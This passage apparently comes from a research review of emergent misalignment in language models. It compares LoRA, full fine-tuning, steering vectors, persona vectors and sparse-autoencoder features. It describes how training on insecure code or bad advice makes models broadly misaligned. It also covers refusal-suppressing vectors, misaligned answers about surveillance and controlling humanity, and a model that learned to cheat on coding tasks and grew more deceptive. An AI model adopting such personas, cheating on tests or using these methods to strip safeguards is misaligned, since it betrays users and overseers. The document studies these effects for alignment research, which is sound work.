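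If the adapter worked by adding a constant vector, that vector should work at its natural size, as Wang and colleagues' vectors did on the functions task. Ward and colleagues' reasoning adapters had a similar problem, needing vectors more than 50 times the normal size. One possible reason is that the vectors were measured on unrelated text, where the adapter may add only a small vector. Measuring what the adapter adds on the misalignment questions would test this.

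A consistent direction also doesn't guarantee an effect. The adapter at layer 51 added vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, but neither the adapter nor its vector caused noticeable misalignment. The rank-32 adapters were more consistent than the rank-4 ones, so a tight rank limit does not explain why the vectors were parallel.

Training a vector directly works better, even with a single example. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* trained four vectors on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to make the model insert one piece of malicious code into a web server. When steered with one of these vectors and another that suppressed refusals, the model gave harmful answers to the usual open-ended questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it mentioned surveillance in up to 27 of 100 answers, and in none without steering. The refusal-suppressing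 vector by itself caused much less misalignment.

Using a fixed vector probably helped here. The original insecure-code experiments needed many varied examples, perhaps because full fine-tuning or LoRA can memorize a few, which a fixed vector has much less capacity to do. The training objective may also have helped, since it set a fixed target probability for the malicious code instead of maximizing it.

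The cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, with a median of 0.27. If the vectors share a part, it would make up about a quarter of their squared length, by the reasoning above. Much of that part may be about malicious code rather than misalignment in general, because all four vectors came from similar prompts about the same kind of program. A fifth vector, which made the model answer an ordinary question with "Killing all humans", had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the others. Still, an average of the code vectors produced misaligned answers in an informal check, as expected if they share a part.

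The steering strength also changed the kind of misalignment. At low strengths the model talked about suppressing dissent, while at high strengths it talked about hacking and wrote code. Two experimenters could therefore extract the same vector, test it at different strengths, and disagree about whether it represents a general trait.

### Frozen directions with retrained strengths

In *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026), Wen, Song and colleagues separated the direction of a LoRA update from its strength. They trained a rank-1 adapter on every adapted matrix of Qwen2.5-7B, froze the read and write directions, discarded the strengths, and learned one new strength per matrix from the same data. This reduced the trained parameters from about 2.5 million to 196. The retrained adapter averaged 88.7% accuracy on eight commonsense tests, compared with 88.5% for the original. With Llama 3 8B, the averages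 were 87.5% and 87.2%.

So once the directions are known, suitable strengths are easy to find. This doesn't show that the directions existed in the pretrained model, because the first round of training had already fitted 2.5 million numbers to the task, and freezing the directions preserves most of that information. The result also doesn't show that other directions would have failed. Training 196 strengths on random directions would be a useful control.

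Another result in the same paper suggests that different write directions can work. Wen and colleagues' method reads from the main directions of the model's activations and writes along learned mixtures of fixed random vectors. It scored 88.9% on Qwen, compared with 88.8% for rank-8 LoRA. If it used 16 read directions, each write vector was a mixture of 256 random vectors in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and even the best such mixture would typically have a cosine of only about 0.27 with any given target direction. But every method they tried on Qwen scored between 87.8% and 88.9%, so these tests may be too easy to show which directions matter. No one has yet run the experiment on a trait such as misalignment, where a wrong direction might make a larger difference.

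## Does the same data move a model the same way under LoRA and full fine-tuning?

In Qwen2.5-32B, whether LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same effect depends on the data. Training on bad medical advice makes the model broadly misaligned under both methods, but training on insecure code does so under LoRA and hardly at all under full fine-tuning. Both results come from Drake and Eberstadt, who made the most detailed comparison of the two methods on a single trait. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had trained all their open-weight models with LoRA, and in *Open problems in emergent misalignment* they listed full fine-tuning as something to try.

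### A rank sweep at FAR.AI

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that LoRA itself causes the misalignment. In this account, an adapter has too little capacity to build new features for writing insecure code, so training instead amplifies a malicious character already in the model that would write such code. Cundy calls this "method-acting".

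If this is right, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks. Very low-rank adapters would learn too little to change the model much, and very high-rank ones could learn the coding skill directly, as full fine-tuning presumably does.

Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds at each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50, and fell at higher ranks.

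The peak is weak evidence, and Cundy points out most of the reasons. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Some other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment was still statistically significant at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little of it. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to store the model's weights at 4-bit precision to save memory, so rank was not the only thing that changed.

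The coherence filter could also produce some of the fall in measured misalignment at high ranks, even if the model's character stayed the same. Models with lower loss answered more often with code, which the judge tends to rate as incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned. Cundy could not run full fine-tuning because it needed too much memory.

### Insecure code and medical advice under both methods

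Drake and Eberstadt ran both full fine-tuning and rank-32 LoRA, each for one pass through the insecure-code data. They then sampled 100 answers from every model to each of the usual eight questions. Over four seeds, 109 of 3,200 answers were misaligned after LoRA (3.4%) and 11 of 3,200 after full fine-tuning (0.3%). The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, also gave more misaligned answers after LoRA (1.8%) than after full fine-tuning (0.06%). Both methods used zero weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the difference.

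Training a LoRA adapter on secure code instead gave about 0.1% misaligned answers, so the adapter alone doesn't cause the misalignment. The rate also depends on the random seed. The four LoRA runs gave 5.1%, 5.5%, 2.9% and 0.1%, and the last was no more misaligned than its secure-code control.

When the training data was bad medical advice, the choice of method made little difference. In the instruct model, 25.1% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning. In the base model, the rates were 28.5% and 21.3%. After training on good medical advice, at most 1% of answers were misaligned under either method. These are single runs, but the rates after full fine-tuning are high enough to rule out that it prevents emergent misalignment in general.

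### Is the gap due to the training recipe?

The main LoRA and full fine-tuning runs used different training code, hardware, learning rates and gradient clipping. To check whether these differences mattered, Drake and Eberstadt retrained LoRA with the full fine-tuning script, optimizer and learning rate. With LoRA, 3.5% of the instruct model's answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning with the same seed.

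They also tried five recipes for full fine-tuning. The table gives the number of misaligned answers out of 800, and the number of coherent prose answers from the insecure-code model.

| Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, insecure code | Misaligned, secure code | Coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.159 | 6 | 2 | 196 |
| 0.00001 | 0.178 | 7 | 1 | 429 |
| 0.00002 (main recipe) | 0.202 | 1 | 2 | 87 |
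| 0.00002, three passes | 0.088 | 0 | 2 | 81 |
| 0.00005 | 0.277 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The two smaller learning rates are more informative than the main recipe, whose rate seems too high because the loss after one pass was lower at both smaller rates. The main recipe also made the model answer nearly every question with code, which left few answers that could count as misaligned. Across the two smaller rates, training on insecure code produced 13 misaligned answers and training on secure code produced 3. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven toward insecure code only about 1% of the time, so full fine-tuning on insecure code probably causes a little misalignment.

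These recipes also make the gap between the methods look smaller. At the two smaller rates, at most 13 of 625 coherent prose answers from full fine-tuning were misaligned (about 2%), compared with about 6% for rank-32 LoRA in one seed. So when the model answers in prose, LoRA produces perhaps three times as much misalignment as full fine-tuning, rather than the tenfold difference in the headline figures.

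How well each method fit the data doesn't explain the rest of the gap in misalignment. At the lowest learning rate, full fine-tuning reached a loss of 0.159, about the same as LoRA's in the shared script, but its misalignment rate was 0.75%, compared with 3.5% for LoRA.

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Drake and Eberstadt prompted the fully fine-tuned model to reason step by step so that it would answer in prose more often. The share of prose answers rose from 26% to 88%, but only 2 of the 114 coherent ones were misaligned. The model's tendency to answer in code had apparently not concealed much misalignment.

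### Is it rank, or how far training went?

Within LoRA, misalignment fell as the rank rose. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 10.4% of answers were misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Among answers in coherent prose, the rate still fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%. Drake and Eberstadt see full fine-tuning as the high-capacity end of this trend.

However, a higher-rank adapter also trains further in the same number of steps. They repeated the rank 1 and rank 64 runs once at a lower learning rate and once at a higher one. The table lists the six runs from highest to lowest final loss.

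| Rank | Learning rate | Final loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

In the last column, misalignment rises and then falls as the loss goes down, a pattern that can be described without rank. Every rank-64 run ended with a lower loss than every rank-1 run, so these data can't separate the effect of rank from that of further training. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment at every learning rate. But at the lowest rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and rank 64 produced more misalignment, so they describe the trend as a dose effect of rank and learning rate together. A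 fairer test would compare rank-1 and rank-64 adapters stopped at the same loss.

The same table may explain why the two rank curves disagree. Cundy found little misalignment at the lowest ranks, while Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1. With a low learning rate, small adapters barely train, and misalignment rises with rank. With a higher learning rate, misalignment falls with rank, and at a learning rate in between, it could peak at a middle rank. The experiments also used different versions of the model and different prompt formats, so this is only a plausible explanation.

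Other LoRA experiments support the rising part of the curve better than the falling part. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi-4 models on a range of harmful datasets and found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but no run fit the data equally well with much less misalignment. Their clearest example uses risky financial advice, so the fall at low loss may be specific to insecure code.

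The effect of LoRA rank is also disputed for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on unrelated data generated by a teacher model that has the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer rises and then falls as rank increases, with a peak that depends on the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. But when *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately at each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 for all four animals tested. Undertrained low-rank adapters could therefore explain the initial rise in the first paper's results, and perhaps the rise in Cundy's.

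In the tuned experiments, full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference, which resembles the insecure-code result, but this may depend on the measure used. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained models that handle both text and images, and measured how much more probable the trait's answer became. That increase hardly changed between rank 8 and rank 256, and fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats still drew cats more often than the original model did. A trait can apparently become more likely without appearing in many sampled answers. For insecure code, one could check this by measuring the probability that each fully fine-tuned model assigns to a fixed set of misaligned answers.

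Drake and Eberstadt also ran the rank comparison on the 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. They conclude that the effect depends on model size, but they tested these two models with only one learning rate and one seed. The 32-billion-parameter model would have shown no misalignment at rank 1 if they had tried only the lowest learning rate.

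### Which way do the activations move?

To compare the methods inside the model, Drake and Eberstadt measured activation drift, the shift in average activations, on two sets of texts. They then computed the cosine between this drift and their misalignment direction, which came from LoRA-trained models. The first column of results below uses the answers they had used to compute the direction. The second uses 200 answers that the original instruct model gave to twenty other questions.

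| Training on insecure code | Original texts | Independent texts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original texts, LoRA moves the model toward the misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moves it away. On the independent texts, every cosine with that direction is negative, though LoRA's are still less negative than full fine-tuning's. The order is less clear among the low ranks, where the cosines at ranks 1, 8 and 32 are all between −0.03 and −0.04, although misalignment was twice as common at rank 1 as at rank 32.

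The result holds up better in the base model, where the cosine on the independent texts was +0.12 for LoRA and −0.18 for full fine-tuning. It also doesn't depend entirely on a direction taken from LoRA, because the second misalignment vector, which Drake and Eberstadt built without fine-tuning, gives the same signs in the base model. In the instruct model, full fine-tuning again has the most negative cosine.

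Two other results cast doubt on the drift as the cause of the behavior. The LoRA seed that produced almost no misaligned answers still moved 6.6 units along the direction, not far below the five-seed average of 7.9. Full fine-tuning moved the model against the direction by about the same amount whether the code was insecure or secure, with average cosines of −0.073 and −0.065, so the backward movement seems to come from full fine-tuning on code in general.

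These cosines are all small. A cosine of 0.17 means the misalignment direction accounts for about 3% of the drift's squared length. Most of the drift in the instruct model is along another direction, which runs from the base model's average activations to the instruct model's. On insecure code, the drift's cosine with this direction was −0.75 for LoRA and −0.80 for full fine-tuning, so both methods mainly moved the model back toward its base version. Training on secure code had the same effect. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to training an instruct model on code without its usual chat format.

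These two cosines also limit how different the methods' overall drifts can be. If one vector has a cosine of −0.75 with a given direction and another has −0.80, the cosine between them must be at least 0.2, and it is 0.6 if their remaining parts are orthogonal to each other. These figures are approximate here because the reported values are for a band of layers. The same data probably moved the instruct model in broadly similar directions under both methods, which differ in a small part of the movement that seems to matter more for the trait.

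### Does the weight update favor the misalignment direction?

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the direction in the weights. For a unit vector p and a weight update ΔW with d outputs, their measure, called enrichment, is

d‖pᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm. It averages 1 over random directions. In the instruct model, LoRA scored 3.7 on insecure code and 1.7 on secure code, while full fine-tuning scored about 1.4 on both. A rank-32 update has only a few directions to write along, so its score for a random p varies more, but even then the standard deviation would be about 0.25 for one matrix with equally strong modes. A score of 3.7 is therefore unlikely to be luck.

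The direction still accounts for a very small part of the update. With 5,120 outputs, 3.7 times chance is 0.07% of the update's squared size. Drake and Eberstadt describe this as "recruiting" a direction, which may suggest a much larger share.

The bigger concern is that the direction came from LoRA models, so it may include part of what the adapters added. Other adapters trained on the same data may add the same part. If so, the direction would match LoRA updates better than full fine-tuning updates, even if it played no special role in the original model.

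To check this, Drake and Eberstadt measured enrichment for the independently built vector, after predicting that LoRA would favor it too. It didn't, and scores for all the models were between 1.04 and 1.49. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the two vectors have a cosine of only 0.35 to 0.55. Suppose LoRA's update really does favor the first direction by a factor of 3.7 and treats everything orthogonal to it at the chance level. With a cosine of c, the second vector should score about

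3.7c² + (1 − c²)

which is between 1.3 and 1.8. The test could hardly have told a real effect from an artifact. The weight evidence therefore neither supports nor excludes a misalignment direction that LoRA finds ready-made.

A symmetric test would extract one direction from LoRA and another from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on insecure code produces too few misaligned answers to average, but the test could use bad medical advice instead. With 800 sampled answers, the two instruct models would give about 200 and 177 misaligned ones, more than enough to compute a direction from each. Drake and Eberstadt trained both models, so measuring the cosine between the two directions would not require any new fine-tuning.

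### Smaller updates and truncated updates

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the insecure-code result occurs because full fine-tuning changes the weights too much. They added a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights, at three strengths. Misalignment stayed low, at 0.75%, 0.62% and 1.12%, compared with 0.12% without the penalty. They conclude that the structure of the update matters more than its size.

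But the penalty also prevented the model from learning the task. The rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 1.1% with the weakest penalty and to zero with the other two. We wouldn't expect a model that hasn't learned to write insecure code to become misaligned from it. A better test would use a penalty weak enough to preserve the coding behavior, or would limit LoRA and full fine-tuning to updates of equal size.

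Full fine-tuning might also make the same misaligned change as LoRA, along with weaker changes that cancel it. If so, keeping only the strongest modes of each matrix's update should reveal it. Drake and Eberstadt kept the strongest R modes and measured the drift again. The cosine with the misalignment direction was −0.12 for R = 1 and −0.08 for R = 32, the same as for the whole update, while a trained rank-32 LoRA gave +0.14. The truncated models gave at most 1.5% misaligned answers, about the same rate as when the secure-code update was truncated.

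So LoRA does not just learn the strongest modes of the full update. We can't tell from this whether expressivity or implicit bias is responsible, because the best rank-32 update need not be a truncated version of the best unrestricted update. With bad medical advice, by contrast, the misalignment returned gradually as R increased, nearly reaching the full rate by R = 256. The misaligned behavior after full fine-tuning on this data apparently depends on many modes.

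Full fine-tuning also doesn't seem to pass through a misaligned phase. At eight checkpoints in one run, misalignment was never above 0.75%. The first checkpoint was after 11 of 750 steps, when most answers were still prose.

### Is misalignment a cheap way to reduce the loss?

Drake and Eberstadt attribute these results to how far the data is from misaligned behavior and how much capacity the method has. Insecure code is far from the broad misalignment the evaluation measures. A method with limited capacity can't easily build a dedicated mechanism for writing such code, so it strengthens an existing misaligned trait that helps a little. Full fine-tuning builds the dedicated mechanism instead. Bad medical advice is much closer to broad misalignment, so any method that fits it makes the model broadly misaligned. This explanation extends Cundy's hypothesis to a case where full fine-tuning doesn't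 prevent broad misalignment.

The trait can be a shortcut only if moving along the misalignment direction reduces the training loss. In the original instruct model, the slope of the loss on insecure code was −0.52 along that direction and about zero along a random one, so the shortcut exists. In the 7-billion-parameter model, where LoRA on insecure code produced little misalignment, the slope was close to zero.

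However, the slope was −0.37 for secure code, so about 70% of the benefit doesn't depend on the code being insecure. It may come from something else in the direction, such as the plain text format or a tendency to write code. LoRA training on secure code moved the model only about a twentieth as far along the direction as training on insecure code did, whereas we would expect perhaps 70% as far if LoRA followed the slope. The slope at the start of training therefore doesn't predict the movement, though later gradients might.

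After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004, which Drake and Eberstadt interpret as the direction having become redundant. A small slope is also what we would expect near the end of any successful training run, in every direction that training could use. What makes their result more interesting is that other datasets left larger slopes, in the same order as their misalignment rates:

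| Dataset, full fine-tuning | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky finance | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the datasets by how openly harmful they look gives a different order. An independent rating ranked extreme-sports advice as the most explicitly harmful of the four and medical advice third. But a random ordering of four datasets would match the order of the slopes one time in 24. The slopes also come from models that have already been trained, so they can't be used to predict which dataset will cause misalignment.

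The evidence that full fine-tuning builds a dedicated mechanism for insecure code is weaker. By the end of the checkpointed run, 10.8% of the insecure-code model's output on the coding test counted as insecure, compared with 9.7% for the secure-code control. Its average security score was only slightly lower, at 32 compared with 37. In a larger comparison over three seeds, 19.5% of coherent code was insecure after insecure-code training and 13.7% after secure-code training. Full fine-tuning evidently taught the model some of the narrow behavior, but it may have misaligned the model less than LoRA did partly because the model learned less of what distinguishes the two datasets.

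The same problem affects the rank trend. Drake and Eberstadt report that the rate of insecure code rose from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64, as expected if higher rank gives the adapter more capacity to learn the skill. But higher-rank models also wrote more code, and the share of coherent code that was insecure barely changed, from 10.3% at rank 1 to 10.2% at rank 64.

Limited capacity isn't enough to cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 LoRA on the same insecure code but described it in the prompt as a requested security exercise, the model gave no misaligned answers in 800 for any of three seeds, compared with about 5% without the description. This fits the shortcut account, because a malicious character no longer helps to predict the code, but it fits equally well with the simpler view that the model learns what the examples imply about the assistant.

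Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on insecure code in 12 open-weight models. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task, on average, by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. This order is harder to reconcile with the idea that LoRA uses misalignment as a shortcut to learning the task, since we would then expect the two to appear together. However, misalignment may have begun earlier than they detected, because a small early increase would not reach significance.

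The size threshold was also much higher. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Capacity relative to the task could still matter, but a rank-32 adapter was not enough to produce the effect in most models.

Misalignment might also fall as rank rises because of how the adapter is initialized. The adapter's read vectors, the rows of A, start out random, so early in training the adapter also affects unrelated inputs, most strongly at low rank. This spillover might spread the effect of insecure code to unrelated questions even if training doesn't favor easily learned traits. Starting A from the main directions of the model's activations on code would reduce the spillover at the same rank. If rank-1 misalignment then fell sharply, the adapter's starting point would explain more of it than the model's existing traits.

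The distance part of the account is still mostly descriptive. When distance from misaligned behavior was measured directly, it was nearly the same for medical advice and code. Drake and Eberstadt correctly predicted that medical advice would misalign the model under LoRA, but earlier LoRA experiments on the same dataset had already made that likely.

### Full fine-tuning in other models

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice has misaligned Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so this half of the result is fairly secure within the Qwen2.5 family. The evidence on insecure code is more limited. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Drake and Eberstadt found 16 misaligned answers in 400 after LoRA and 1 in 160 after full fine-tuning, using one seed. They wanted to test the contrast outside Qwen, but in Gemma-2-27B even LoRA produced only 1.7% misaligned answers, compared with 0.5% for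 secure code, which left little room to detect a reduction under full fine-tuning.

A small result from another model family is the reverse of the Qwen result when only coherent answers are counted. Kaczér, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Olmo-2-7B-Instruct on insecure code and found 1.90% misaligned answers after LoRA and 1.87% after full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also made 67% of the answers incoherent, compared with 18% for LoRA. Among coherent answers, 5.6% were therefore misaligned after full fine-tuning and 2.3% after LoRA.

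These figures are preliminary, and the poster lists no secure-code control for this model. In the larger Olmo model, LoRA on secure code gave 1.96%, so a rate near 1.9% may reflect general damage. The model is incoherent two-thirds of the time, probably because the learning rate was too high, and full fine-tuning at a lower rate might settle the question with little compute.

GPT-4o might be a stronger counterexample. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o and found that wrong advice in several other fields caused more misalignment than code did. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the paper does not report whether the training changed all the weights. The original GPT-4o experiments used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and *Open problems in emergent misalignment* says this service certainly uses some parameter-efficient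 method, though which one is unknown. If OpenAI's own experiments also used an adapter, GPT-4o would not contradict the Qwen result.

LoRA and full fine-tuning look more alike when the data teach facts instead of traits. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on documents about cake baking, a drug approval and abortion in Kansas. Under both methods, the difference in activations between the trained and original models revealed the subject of the documents, and steering with that difference produced text about the subject. These traces were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning, so an adapter isn't necessary to produce a readable direction. However, the comparison measured how readable the traces were, and different directions can reveal the same subject, so it doesn't show that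 the two methods moved the activations the same way.

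## What evidence is there that the model supplied the direction?

Training several kinds of adapter on the same data helps rule out the adapter as the source of a direction. Building a direction without any fine-tuning rules out the data too, but someone still has to show that fine-tuning uses that direction.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training on bad medical advice makes a model misaligned on other subjects, when a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally would also fit the data. They trained both the narrow and the general solution in a 48-layer chat model, each as a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA at layer 24.

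Ordinary fine-tuning finds the general solution. After 6,000 examples, about 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, and about 60% of its answers to medical questions contained bad advice. The narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice only on medical questions, was much harder to get. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce it. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

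What worked was a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The training loss became

cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

GPT-4o wrote the examples for the second term, keeping the structure of the medical examples but changing the field to another, such as finance. The penalty is zero only if the trained model gives the same next-token probabilities as the original on these examples, so a large λ discourages any change outside medicine. Models trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models looked narrow but became broadly misaligned when their trained parameters were scaled up, so they had learned the general solution at a strength too low to show.

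Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions in three ways:

- They rescaled the trained parameters and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller norm.
- They replaced the parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise orthogonal to x. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
- They removed the KL penalty and kept training. The narrow solution turned into the general one.

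All of this held for both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters, which is some evidence that the preference for general misalignment doesn't depend on the adapter.

The adapter did affect how much data it took to learn the general behavior. When trained for many epochs on a small set of examples, the rank-1 adapter stayed narrow with about 4 examples and sometimes became general with 5. The rank-32 adapter stayed narrow with 15 to 25, presumably because it can memorize more examples.

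### Does the comparison favor the model?

The general solution's lower medical loss nearly follows from the set-up. Ordinary training minimizes the medical loss alone, while narrow training minimizes the medical loss plus a penalty. If both succeed, the narrow solution can't have the lower medical loss. The return to general misalignment is more informative because it shows that training can move from the narrow solution to the general one by reducing the medical loss.

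The noise test is also harder to interpret than it looks. The formula preserves the length of x only if y is equally long, so a solution with a larger norm receives more noise in absolute terms. The narrow solutions usually needed the larger norm, so they usually received more noise.

Which solution has the "smaller norm" can depend on what is measured. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 changes the total size of a LoRA's parameters but leaves its update unchanged. The norm of the product BA avoids this problem, but it still ignores the inputs. At rank 1, the adapter adds s(a·x)b to the layer's output for input x. A general solution can read from a component that every input shares, while a narrow one has to read from whatever distinguishes medical questions. If the shared component is ten times as long as the distinguishing one, the narrow solution's a must be ten times as long to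 add the same amount of b. That difference in norm would not be evidence of whether the model favors the write vector b.

A steering vector has no read vector, so its norm is easier to interpret. But the same vector is added at every token, so its effect can be narrow only if later layers respond to it differently on different subjects. The method itself therefore makes narrow effects harder to achieve.

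All three forms are also constrained changes to one layer. The rank-32 adapter is the fairest test of the three because it has the most capacity to respond differently to medical questions, and Soligo and colleagues report similar results with LoRA on every layer. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful text also reaches the general solution, and Drake and Eberstadt report that the same group found this in both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5. But reaching the general solution doesn't show that a narrow one would have a higher loss in those cases.

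One possible reason for the general solution's lower loss, unrelated to adapters, is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and cross-entropy is very high for confident mistakes. If a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90, its average loss is 0.105. If a narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95% of the questions but mistakes the rest for non-medical and gives it 0.01, its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its loss is 0.279. The training data contain no question where good advice is the right answer, so being misaligned everywhere does not raise the training loss.

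This would explain why training favors an unconditional change, but not why an unconditional change toward bad medical advice also makes the model produce text about wanting to control humanity. The medical data contain nothing about controlling humanity, and a steering vector of a few thousand numbers has little room to encode it. The link between the two behaviors almost certainly comes from the pretrained model, even if the exact vector does not.

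### Persona vectors built from prompts

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find a trait's direction with prompts alone. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. A judge model removes answers that don't follow the instructions, and the vector is the difference between the average activations on the two remaining sets of answers. No weights change, so neither an adapter nor a harmful dataset could have supplied the direction.

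Such vectors exist very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. Usable vectors for some traits, including evil, appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors also steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Most of the results replicated in a second open model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

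A direction for evil can exist before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may use it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that vectors built from prompts predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning and can be used to control them.

An independent test of control found a weaker effect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages sycophancy or hallucination. They added a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The idea is that the weights don't need to learn a trait that the vector already provides. The table shows how strongly each model expressed the trait after fine-tuning, from 0 to 100%. Models trained without the vector all scored between 89 and 100%.

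| Model, with the vector added in training | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76% | 70% |

If fine-tuning produced each trait only by a shift along its persona vector, the strongest steering should have prevented much more of the trait. Steering with the hallucination vector affected refusals more than hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 72% to 4%. Training on the hallucination data had probably damaged the model's refusals, and steering seems to have prevented most of that damage but left most of the hallucination. These results come from single runs with steering at one layer, so they may understate what the method can do.

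### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and can often guess what one represents from the text that activates it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, using text from its pretraining data. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore did not influence which directions were in the dictionary.

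Fine-tuning did influence which features the team picked. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 most promising features, and steered GPT-4o with each. Ten stood out as causes of misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

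The change in this feature also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in their main comparison, but they had ranked the features using nine of those misaligned models, which weakens this evidence. Mixing good and bad data gave a better test. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned behavior did not appear until the share of bad examples was somewhere between 25% and 75%. The activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

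Different datasets made different features more active. Obviously wrong advice did this to two sarcasm features, subtly wrong advice to one for understatement, and insecure code produced the most unusual pattern. It looks as if the model supplied a set of directions and the data determined the mixture. We can't tell how much the training method mattered, since the paper does not compare methods. The toxic persona feature also doesn't account for every misaligned answer. GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers, along with many incoherent ones, after training on ordinary human-written data, without much activity in this feature.

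### Predicting misalignment without a direction

The original model's activations can predict where misalignment will appear after fine-tuning, even if nobody extracts a misalignment direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures use the best layer for each combination, but the pattern held across many layers. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

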